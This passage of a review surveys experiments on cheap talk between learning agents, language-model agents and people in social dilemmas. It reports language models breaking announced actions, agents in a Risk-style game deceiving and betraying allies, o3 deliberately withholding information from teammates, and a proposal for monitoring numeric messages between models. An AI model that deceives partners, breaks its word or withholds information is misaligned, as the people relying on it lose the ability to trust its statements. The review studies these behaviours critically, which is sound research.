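In the experiments above, the channel was always available, but in many real settings agents have to be in the right place to communicate. Two satellites, for example, may need a clear line of sight. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that first have to find out where their messages will get through.

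A sender and a receiver started in separate rooms. The sender knew which of two exits was correct, and the receiver had to choose one. The sender could send a hint only when both were in working phone booths. Both earned 1 point if the receiver chose correctly and lost half a point if it didn't, so guessing earned each of them 0.25 points on average.

Lo and colleagues tried five standard methods, including one with an influence reward like that of Jaques and colleagues, and none did better than guessing. The agents had no conflict of interest, and a simple code would have solved the problem. But they got no reward for going to a booth until they also had a code, and they couldn't develop a code without going to the booths. Rewarding influence didn't help because messages had no influence outside the booths.

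Lo and colleagues solved this by splitting training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded the sender for reaching places where its choices could change what the receiver observed, and used a method that kept the agents from settling on a code too early. In the second, they used the receiver's errors to adjust the sender's messages directly. The agents then did much better than guessing, but did only as well as guessing when the researchers left out either the reward for finding the channel or the direct adjustment of messages. When there were several booths, the agents also learned to prefer a reliable booth to a closer one that lost messages.

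This method might not work for agents with diverging goals. The reward for finding the channel might still bring them to the booths, but it wouldn't give the sender a reason to be honest there. The second stage would be even less suitable, because it adjusts the sender to serve the receiver's goal.

### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

If the same networks use a channel when they share a reward but not when their rewards are separate, incentives are a likely cause. Cao and colleagues found this pattern in the symbols-only game when they compared prosocial and self-interested agents. In the phone booth experiment, the agents already shared a reward and started communicating only after a change in training, so incentives can't have been the obstacle.

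The evidence from Cleanup and Harvest is harder to interpret. Plain cheap talk failed there, either because the agents' interests conflicted or because five agents learning at once never found a code. Jaques and colleagues changed the speaker's reward, which could have helped with either problem. They also trained agents on a mixture of their own points and everyone else's, which raised the group's total, but they didn't examine whether such agents would use an ordinary message channel. Without that comparison, we can't tell which problem caused the failure. The higher totals were also shared very unequally. In Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a positive score.

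Agents may also have nothing useful to say. When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, their agents never learned to communicate. When the agents' interests partly matched, each settled on a single action. Once an agent has learned what its partner always does, an announcement gives it no new information.

The two agents can settle on the worse outcome before their messages mean anything. Suppose two untrained agents play the Stag Hunt and choose each action half the time. Hunting stag then earns 4.5 points on average and hunting rabbits earns 7.5, so both learn to hunt rabbits. Their symbols are still random, so they can't use them to arrange a stag hunt. Later, neither agent hunts stag often enough for the other to learn that a symbol signals it.

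According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning in a stag hunt tends to lead agents to the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure what their partner will do, rather than the one that rewards both more. Both agents would gain from agreeing to hunt stag, so this is mainly a failure of training. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, agents that care only about their own points would defect even if they had learned to communicate perfectly.

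## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the neural networks in the previous section, language models start with a shared language. But a message between them also adds text to a prompt, which can change what a model does even if the text has nothing to do with the game.

### A sentence before every round

Lorè and colleagues paired copies of the same model, using four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game in which a player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. The prompt described each game either neutrally or as a choice facing two businesses, two companies negotiating environmental policy, two friends, two colleagues or two nations.

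The experiment had 19,200 pairs of agents, 100 for each combination. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half of the pairs, both agents wrote one short sentence before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had finished. Each cell in the table shows the figure for pairs without messages, then the figure for pairs with them.

| | Switched action between rounds | Both cooperated | Points per agent per round |
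|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 69% → 23% | 42% → 72% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 74% → 22% | 48% → 75% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 54% → 15% | 56% → 83% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 58% → 15% | 58% → 83% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

Across all four games, messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. It rose significantly in five, and in all five the description presented the players as friends or colleagues.

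Without messages, about 92% of the Qwen agents and 83% of the Granite agents changed their action after every round. An agent choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time, on average. Retaliation doesn't explain the pattern either. Two agents that copy each other's last move alternate only if they start with different actions, so in each round one cooperates and the other defects. In Snowdrift and Harmony, however, most of the alternating pairs cooperated together in one round and defected together in the next. A tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would fit this pattern, but Lorè and colleagues didn't test it by changing how the prompt lists earlier rounds, nor did they swap the labels A and B.

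In Harmony, alternating is a mistake. Mutual cooperation earns 5 points and mutual defection earns none, so a pair that alternates together averages 2.5 points a round instead of 5. Messages raised joint cooperation by 26 percentage points in Harmony, almost as much as the 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore come from ending the alternation rather than from resolving a conflict of interest.

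Qwen and Granite account for about 87% of the average fall in switching. Gemma and Falcon alternated much less, so their results better show what talk adds when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma's cooperation rate rose from 72% to 82% and Falcon's from 70% to 80%. In the Stag Hunt, both models already cooperated about nine times out of ten without messages, and messages barely changed that. But this Stag Hunt was much easier than Aumann's. An agent does better choosing stag if it thinks the chance that the other agent will also choose stag is above 1/3, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's version.

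The prompt also told the agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages, which discouraged promises like "I will cooperate". It added that messages weren't binding and that agents should evaluate them critically. Agents without a channel received none of these instructions, so the two groups differed in their prompts as well as in whether they could talk.

### Message content and mere text

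To find out whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed each decision from saved games in which the agents had talked, changing the text shown to the agent but leaving the rest of the prompt the same. They recorded how likely the model was to choose each action, which gives the probability that an agent would switch actions from one round to the next. For example, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next would switch with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The table shows by how many percentage points each text lowered the probability of switching, compared with no text. The unrelated text consisted of statements such as "The sky is blue."

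| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

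In Falcon, unrelated text steadied the agent as much as the partner's message did, and in Qwen it had more than half the effect of the message. Some of the apparent effect of talk in these two models therefore comes from having any text before the choice.

Content matters when the prompt attributes the text to the partner. Unrelated statements attributed this way made every model less steady, and real messages did better than these statements by 21 points in Qwen, 10 in Granite, 6 in Gemma and 5 in Falcon. However, much of this gap comes from the harm done by the unrelated statements. In Gemma and Granite, a real message did no better than silence.

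In Qwen, the partner's message lost two thirds of its effect when the prompt presented it as the agent's own. But the agent's own message worked just as well as the partner's when the prompt presented it as coming from the partner. The effect seems to depend on a sensible message that appears to come from the partner, and it may not matter much which message that is.

The replays can't explain the whole effect of talk. Granite agents switched about 73 points less often when they could talk, yet deleting the latest message made almost no difference. Earlier messages, and the steadier record of play that came with them, may have mattered more. The replayed games also came from pairs that already switched rarely, so there was little switching left to prevent. Every replay kept the long instructions about messaging, so the replays couldn't show whether those instructions made the agents switch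 less.

*When Numbers Start Talking* had agents exchange English sentences, numbers chosen as a message, numbers produced without any instruction to communicate, random numbers from a computer, or nothing. In one-shot games, the agents' actions depended measurably on numbers another agent had written but not on the random ones, so they were responding to something in the messages. The effect on cooperation varied unpredictably between GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Messages with some structure tended to reduce cooperation in pairs that included an agent prompted to be selfish.

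### One word in a group of four

The largest reported effect of talk comes from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), in which four different models played a Stag Hunt together. The cooperation rate rose from zero without communication to 96.7% when each model could first send the others a single word. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. Madmoun and Lahlou also report a rise from zero to full cooperation with GPT-4o and o1-preview.

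A larger group makes hunting stag riskier. If the hunt needs all four players, an agent that is 90% sure each of the others will join has only a 73% chance that all three will. Models from the same family may coordinate more easily without communicating because they tend to make the same choice.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a harder case, a ten-round public-goods game in which members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. They ran it with two multipliers on contributions.

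| | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions multiplied by 1.6, no messages | 48% | 184.4 |
| Contributions multiplied by 1.6, messages | 71% | 127.5 |
| Contributions multiplied by 4, no messages | 55% | 457.9 |
| Contributions multiplied by 4, messages | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, talk raised contributions by almost half and cut payoffs by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this loss to the exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. But exploitation can't lower the average payoff because it only moves tokens between members, and higher contributions should have raised it, so the loss must come from punishment. The students at Brown University faced the same return on contributions and could also punish, but they contributed nearly everything when they could chat.

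The higher multiplier removes the conflict of interest, because in a group of four each contributed token returns exactly one token to the contributor. So the perfect cooperation in that version doesn't show that one word can overcome a temptation to free-ride.

### Departing from an announced action

Unlike these experiments, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model does what it said it would do. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for groups of three to five. The prompt gave the rules, told the model which action it had "publicly announced", summarized the others' announcements and asked what it would actually do. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer.

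On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by their effects, assuming that all the other agents did what they had announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when it was possible.

| Class | Model's own payoff | Group outcome | Example | Rate |
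|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse | volunteers after announcing that it wouldn't, when nobody else will | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | worse | orders an expensive dish after announcing a cheap one, when everyone splits the bill | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | doesn't rise | better | orders a cheap dish after announcing an expensive one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | doesn't rise | no better | goes to a bar after announcing that it would stay home, and overcrowds it | 19.3% |

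The win-win example comes from a game in which everyone loses 5 dollars if nobody volunteers. A model that volunteers after saying it would not gets 0 instead of −5, and the others get 1 each, so everyone is better off when it breaks its word. By contrast, a diner in a group of three who switches to the expensive dish gains 3 dollars and makes each of the others pay 2 more.

Models that depart from their announcements equally often can behave in opposite ways. In the three-person dining game, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each departed from half of their announcements, but GPT-5's departures were all selfish and DeepSeek's were all altruistic. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish and DeepSeek always ordered the cheap one, so neither model's announcement influenced what it ordered.

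We can compare these rates with those of a program that ignores its own announcement, believes everyone else's and picks the action with the highest payoff. In the public-goods game, it would always contribute nothing, so it would break five of the six possible announcements (0 to 5 tokens), or 83%. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, it would match the lowest effort the others had announced, again breaking 83% of its announcements. In the dining game it would break half. GPT-5's rates in these three games were 83%, 83% and 50%. Indifference to its own announcements would therefore be enough to explain its high overall rate, without any special willingness to deceive.

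This indifference is less surprising given that the models hadn't written the announcements. The researchers assigned them so that every model would face the same scenarios, and instructed each model in the prompt to maximize its payout. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will depart from a stated action more than it tests lying. An agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it means to keep, or announce cooperation to exploit those who believe it. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned announcements would probably break their own too, but they might do so more or less often. Vanberg's experiment with switched partners showed that people are more likely to keep promises they made themselves.

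A low rate of broken announcements isn't clear evidence of good faith either. Qwen3-30B rarely departed from its announced effort in the lowest-effort game, even when cutting back would have saved it money without affecting anyone else. It may have been keeping its word or failed to work out the best reply.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations of 20,428 departures on a five-point scale of awareness. For most models, the majority of explanations scored low, often because they didn't mention the announcement. The researchers conclude that models break promises mostly by maximizing payoffs without reflection, rather than by deliberately deceiving others. The comparison with a pure maximizer supports this, but the explanations are weak evidence, since the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and a model may leave out considerations that affected its choice.

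### Bargaining over a long game

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, let models write their own agreements. In a simplified version of the board game Risk, four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions. On its turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. It can also send troops to help an opponent, which is more tangible than a promise. Nothing enforces the agreements, and the first player to reach its objective wins.

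In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. It then talked Blue into attacking Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, then betrayed Blue to win.

Agents from a mix of six models kept about 70% of their agreements. In about 20% of negotiations, an agent's private reasoning showed that it had sent a deceptive message. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept more of its agreements (78%) but also deceived more often (in 31% of negotiations). An agent can do both, for example by honouring a ceasefire while misleading its partner about its objective. Measuring only whether agents carry out announced actions would miss this kind of deception.

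The researchers then changed one agent's instructions or options and compared its win rate with the usual 22.2%.

| Change to one agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with a single partner | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for a single partner. But an agent that couldn't negotiate faced three opponents who could still make deals with each other. Its low win rate shows the disadvantage of being left out, but we can't infer from it whether the four players would do worse if nobody could talk. The gain from deception is also relative to the other players. Only one player can win, so if all four became more deceptive, their average win rate couldn't rise above 25%.

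Instructing agents to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Agents told to stay with one partner kept 77% of their agreements. Repeated dealings with the same partner may encourage reliability, as the theory of repeated games predicts, though the instruction to stay with one partner could itself have made the agents more loyal.

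The agents in this game kept their agreements more often than Shi and colleagues' models did what they had announced. The agents in this game had negotiated the terms themselves, and their partners could retaliate later, but the two experiments differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

### Who can read the messages, and how they are worded

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of making messages between language models public instead of private. Shi and colleagues' games used a public channel and *Cooperate to Compete* used a private one, but the games had little else in common. O'Neill and colleagues leave broadcast channels to future work. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) comes closer with a public-goods game for ten agents, but it varied whether behaviour was anonymous or public, which changes monitoring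 rather than who can read the messages.

Farrell and Gibbons's theory has not been tested on language models communicating with each other. Researchers could test it by giving a model the payoffs from Battaglini and Makarov's experiment and having it address two listeners separately or together. If the model's honesty varied with the audience as the theory predicts, the listeners' interests would be affecting its messages. If it told the truth equally often in every version, its training or instructions might better explain its behavior.

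An outside observer may also be able to tell that models are communicating without understanding their messages. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, models told to communicate in numbers often reused values from the payoff table, and their messages were not random in any of the four model families. The researchers recommend monitoring such channels for this structure in the messages instead of for changes in behaviour, which varied too much between models.

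No study appears to have directly compared threatening and conciliatory messages between models, either. One reason may be that models seldom threaten each other unprompted. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) classified private messages in games where agents elected a leader, and almost none of the models sent anything that counted as a threat. GPT-4o's messages were 97.5% social, with hardly any deals, while Claude's resembled political negotiation. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages were longer in repeated games than in one-shot games, but length doesn't show whether a message was friendly. Anwar and Georgalos coded promises, threats and attempts at repair, but in games between a person and a model.

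Lorè and colleagues ran the closest test of wording between models. They replayed decisions with one of two sentences from the partner, saying it would either "pursue the mutually beneficial outcome" or "prioritize [its] own highest possible score". They also changed the record to show the partner either cooperating or defecting in the previous round.

Compared with the cooperative sentence, the self-interested one made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch after the partner had cooperated and 24 points less likely after the partner had defected. Granite showed a similar reversal, so in both models the effect of the partner's words depended on what the partner had just done. But the test doesn't show which wording leads to more cooperation, because it measured how steady an agent's choices were, counting an agent that settled on defection as steady, and because neither sentence threatened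 a punishment or offered to end a conflict.

Lorè and colleagues also looked inside Qwen and Falcon for the distinction between the two sentences. They averaged the model's internal activations after each sentence, took the difference and removed this component whenever the model chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At one late layer, this raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%. Qwen still chose with confidence but kept changing its choice from round to round. The researchers didn't compare this with removing a random component, so the effect might not be specific to what the messages mean.

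### What models bring to the game

Language models' training data includes discussions of these games, which makes it hard to tell whether the models are responding to the payoffs or reproducing common analyses. Lorè and colleagues left the names of the games out of their prompts, but a model may still recognize the pattern of payoffs. Shi and colleagues' prompt named the El Farol bar, the standard example in economics of a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded. A model that defects after a friendly message might have calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff, or it might be repeating a textbook answer. Payoffs don't fully explain the behavior Lorè and colleagues observed, since talk had different effects when games with identical payoffs were described as being between friends or between businesses.

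Unlike agents trained by reward, the models adjusted only to the text in their prompts. Madmoun and Lahlou added lessons to these prompts that Claude Opus 4.1 had written about earlier games. Agents that had played a series of games, starting with short Prisoner's Dilemmas, earned 27% less in the final public-goods game than agents without lessons. Some defected from the first round because the lessons had taught them to expect defection. Replacing the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully" raised earnings above those of agents with no lessons. These results show how models respond to a written history, but not whether models trained on their own rewards over many games would keep using a channel honestly.

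The prompts also gave the models their goals. Lorè and colleagues told agents that only their score counted, and O'Neill and colleagues quadrupled the rate of deception with an instruction. Results from such prompts show that a model will often break promises when told to maximize its payoff, but not what it would do if a user simply asked it to reach a fair agreement.

Giving models a common goal doesn't guarantee that they will use a communication channel well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue. To complete tasks, the agents needed information that others held, and sharing it cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it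 could do the rest of the task. Its private reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold information. A small reward for sharing helped models that withheld information. Since the instructions had removed any conflict of interest, researchers can't assume that uncooperative messages between models always come from conflicting payoffs.

These results also make it risky to extrapolate from small models to more capable ones. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between general capability and performance across their eight models. The alternation in Lorè and colleagues' experiment appeared strongly in only two of four models of similar size, and may not occur in larger models or in those trained to reason before answering. Shi and colleagues tested much larger models, but only in one-shot games, and developers have since released more capable models.

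## Experiments that pair people with machines

People keep promises to each other partly because they feel bad about breaking them. A machine may not have such feelings, and people may not feel bad about breaking a promise to a machine. Researchers have tested whether talk still helps people and machines cooperate, first with an algorithm that sent scripted messages and later with language models.

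### An algorithm that announced its plans

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best, S++, cooperated readily with copies of itself. When it played with people, though, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The researchers then gave it a way to talk and called the new version S#. It learns by reward during the game, but it chooses among whole strategies instead of single actions:

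1. Before play, S# uses the payoffs to work out a set of strategies. Five propose a compromise and punish a partner who departs from it, and five propose the same compromises without punishing. The others include one that learns the most profitable response to the partner.
2. S# keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could reach this level.
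3. It follows one strategy for several rounds, then moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff it received.
4. Each strategy comes with a list of states and a phrase for each change of state. What happens in the game determines the next state, and so the next message.

When S# uses a strategy that punishes, it first proposes a plan and threatens to punish its partner for departing from it. It sends praise if the partner complies and a complaint if the partner doesn't. If the partner gained by departing from the plan, S# announces a punishment, carries it out and then sends a message of forgiveness.

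S# punishes a partner that defects until the partner has fewer points than it would have earned by cooperating. Suppose each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. A partner that defects once has 5 points instead of 3. One round of punishment brings its total to 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation. After a second round of punishment it has 7 instead of 9, and S# can stop.

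If the partner proposes a plan that meets the aspiration level, S# chooses among the strategies that fit the plan. It gives less weight to messages from partners who don't follow their own proposals, and stops sending messages if a partner keeps ignoring its proposals.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and a third game with each other and with S#. They chose their messages from a fixed list, and the computer didn't show whether their partner was a person. Talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the pair was two people or a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Even so, participants rated communication with S# about as useful as with people.

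Two copies of S# cooperated even more consistently. Many people broke commitments or defected after establishing cooperation, which S# rarely did. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their commitments and continued to cooperate.

S#'s messages were reliable because its designers derived them from the strategy it was about to follow. A program that learned its messages by reward might learn to make false promises if they increased its reward. The experiment therefore shows that people respond well to a partner with reliable messages, but not that a learning program would send them. Participants also didn't know when they were playing with a machine, so the experiment can't show how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

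### Chatting with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos dealt with both problems by telling participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and letting GPT-5.2 write its own messages and choose its own actions. The 234 participants each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The strategy shares in the table are estimates of how participants played. Tit-for-tat means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

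| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before play | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Time for each chat | – | 180 seconds | 120 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Rounds in which participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
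| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |
| Rounds that followed a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% | 29% |

One conversation before play raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. The increase came from the human participants, who cooperated in 58% of first rounds without chat and about 90% with it. GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round whether or not it could chat.

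The groups without chat and those with human partners played in Birmingham, while both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos recruited similar students and used the same procedures, so a difference between universities is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap. Birmingham students also cooperated 76% of the time when they could chat with each other, so they weren't unusually uncooperative.

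The comparison between partners is less certain. The 8-point gap in favour of the AI was at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. A small difference between the two universities could produce such a gap. Chats with the AI were also longer, to allow for delays in its replies, and this could have contributed. There was no sign that people cooperate less with a machine they can talk to, but the experiment doesn't establish that they cooperate more.

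### Why one conversation was enough

Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants always defected. This was a poor way to exploit GPT-5.2, which usually defected in response. Against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, always defecting brings an expected 105 points per game instead of 150. At 8 pence a point, the difference is worth £3.60 in the game that counted for payment.

Many participants seem not to have known how the AI would respond. In the group without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, so participants learned through play some of what they could have learned from a conversation at the start. In 98% of the messages it sent before play, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the whole game, most often tit-for-tat or something close to it. From these messages, participants could learn that the AI planned to cooperate and would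 respond to defection.

When cooperation broke down in the games with chat, GPT-5.2 had defected first in only 3% to 13% of cases. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further talk was unnecessary because GPT-5.2 was so predictable. In contrast, Dvorak and Fehrler found that pairs of people cooperated more when they could talk every round.

But Dvorak and Fehrler's players also saw false signals of defection, which gave them more to discuss. Anwar and Georgalos didn't include a group in which people chatted with each other only before play. One conversation might also have been enough for two people when each could see exactly what the other did.

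### Less reciprocity, but not always unconditional cooperation

Among participants who chatted every round, tit-for-tat seemed to be the most common strategy with a human partner. With the AI, the most common strategy seemed to be always cooperating, and tit-for-tat didn't appear. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

The evidence for unconditional cooperation is weaker than this suggests. The rise from 15% to 40% wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. An estimated 54% of participants who chatted with the AI every round still used strategies that respond to defection, including grim trigger and one that punishes for two rounds.

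Strategies are also hard to identify when almost everyone cooperates. A person who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player make the same choices until someone defects. Only 16% of rounds with the AI followed a defection, so the estimates rest on a small part of the data. Participants who never saw GPT-5.2 defect may have been willing to retaliate but had no reason to.

In a stricter test, the machine would defect in a few randomly chosen rounds, and researchers would record whether the person retaliates. They would need to repeat the same planned defections with human partners, since people might excuse a machine's defection as a malfunction.

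### Whose threats were empty?

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats only about half the time. In the detailed data, most of these promises and threats came from GPT-5.2. When chat was available every round, 64% of GPT-5.2's messages contained a threat (about 544 threats), compared with 1.6% of the messages people sent to it (about 14).

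The figure of one half comes from 108 messages in which a player made a threat after the partner had defected. GPT-5.2 must have sent at least 94 of these, so it punished between 43% and 57% of the time in these cases, whatever the people did.

Even this doesn't mean that half of its threats were bluffs. Suppose the AI wrote, after a defection, that it would cooperate now but defect if the partner defected again. If it then cooperated, it would have done what it announced, but the analysis would probably count the threat as not carried out. Anwar and Georgalos recognize this difficulty for offers of forgiveness, which often announced one more round of defection first.

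People made more threats when they could chat only before play, with threats in about 11% of their messages. The researchers didn't measure whether people carried out these threats, so the experiment provides little evidence of how seriously people mean their threats to a machine. In the games where people chatted with each other, none of the 932 messages contained a threat.

Most participants cooperated after chatting whether or not they had promised anything, so we can't tell how much the promises themselves mattered. The AI sent 418 of the 441 pre-game messages that promised cooperation in return for cooperation, and players followed 94% of these messages with cooperation. People more often made simple commitments, which appeared in 39% of their pre-game messages to the AI. Even if every first-round defection by a person had broken one of these commitments, people would still have kept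 more than three quarters of them.

People also discussed different things with the AI than with each other. When they could chat every round, 14% of their messages to the AI discussed payoffs and 12% discussed whether a player could be trusted, compared with 6% and 2% of messages between people. GPT-5.2's messages often discussed payoffs and rules, so participants may have been responding to what it wrote.

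### When people cooperate less with machines

Earlier experiments often found a "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but cooperated less with the agents. They did so only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI. A NOMIS Foundation summary describes nine experiments with four standard social dilemmas and a new game about reciprocity.

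These participants expected the machine to cooperate and took advantage of it. If they felt no guilt about breaking a promise to a machine, the promise would give them no reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Participants facing GPT-5.2 had a reason to cooperate, since defecting could lead it to stop cooperating in later rounds. Anwar and Georgalos's results don't contradict those of Karpus and colleagues, because someone who feels no guilt towards a machine can still cooperate with one that retaliates.

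Self-interest can't fully explain why people cooperate with machines. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov also studied one-shot games, where a partner can't retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos report that communication increased cooperation with language models in these games too. People may feel bound by their word even to a machine, or they may prefer to cooperate when they expect the same in return.

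*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when ChatGPT decides for their human partner. In an online experiment with 3,552 people, participants became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. Their behaviour didn't change when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. People often let ChatGPT decide for them, especially when their partners wouldn't be told.

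Disclosure might reduce cooperation, as it did in that experiment, but GPT-5.2's partners knew they were playing with an AI and still cooperated most of the time. The studies differed in their games, models and opportunities to talk, so we can't attribute the contrast to conversation alone.

People sometimes trust machines more than they trust other people. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo ran a trust game in which, in some cases, a machine replaced the person who received the money. The machine made each choice with the same probability as people did. Participants trusted the machine more, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs about others' behaviour and their attitudes to betrayal and uncertainty.

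### Promises written by a machine

A person can also send a promise that a machine has written. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues tested this in an online trust game where the sender couldn't verify what the other player had done. One group couldn't communicate, a second could write freely, and a third could write freely or use a promise generated by ChatGPT.

Communication increased both trust and trustworthiness. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the option to use ChatGPT led people to make promises more often, but others were less likely to believe each promise. Overall trust and efficiency were about the same as with ordinary communication.

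These two changes can cancel out. If half of all players make a promise and listeners believe 80% of those promises, 40% of players are believed, the same share as when 80% make a promise and listeners believe half. A promise that takes no effort to compose may reveal less about its sender, though the experiment didn't isolate this explanation.

The human player still chose whether to keep the promise, so the study covers machine-written words but can't show whether people believe a machine when the machine itself promises to cooperate.

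### When the machine breaks its word

Participants had little reason to doubt GPT-5.2's promises, but a machine with different goals might make the same promises and then defect. In the repeated game, people could still benefit from cooperating with such machines at first if more than about 27% of the machines followed grim trigger and the rest always defected.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, compared language-model agents that differed in how reliably they kept promises. They recruited 1,152 Chinese students for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner. Before every round, each player sent two messages. Some students played with people and others with GPT-4 agents, which had one of three sets of instructions:

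- **Cooperative agents** tried to help their partners. They consistently cooperated and kept their promises.
- **Fair agents** balanced their own interests against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated but occasionally broke promises.
- **Selfish agents** tried to maximize their own payoff and often broke promises.

Students who knew that their partners were machines cooperated about as much with fair agents as other students did with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and about one standard deviation less with selfish ones. The main results were the same when students knew only that a partner might be a machine.

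Students frequently reached agreements to cooperate with all three kinds of agents, but they often broke these agreements, and did so more often with every kind of agent than with people. They rated the cooperative agents' messages higher than the fair agents' messages but cooperated less with the cooperative agents, so higher-rated messages weren't enough to make people reciprocate.

Across the three kinds of agents, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. In the fitted curve, cooperation peaks when about 18% of promises are broken, then falls. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and the instructions changed the agents' messages and choices as well as their reliability, so the results don't show that a designer could increase cooperation by making a reliable machine lie.

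The low cooperation with the most reliable agents may have had little to do with promises, since students could exploit cooperative agents without risk, as participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments did with benevolent machines. Students may have seen fair agents as willing to cooperate but not to be exploited. Those who played with fair agents also expected other students to cooperate more, and such expectations best predicted whether a student cooperated.

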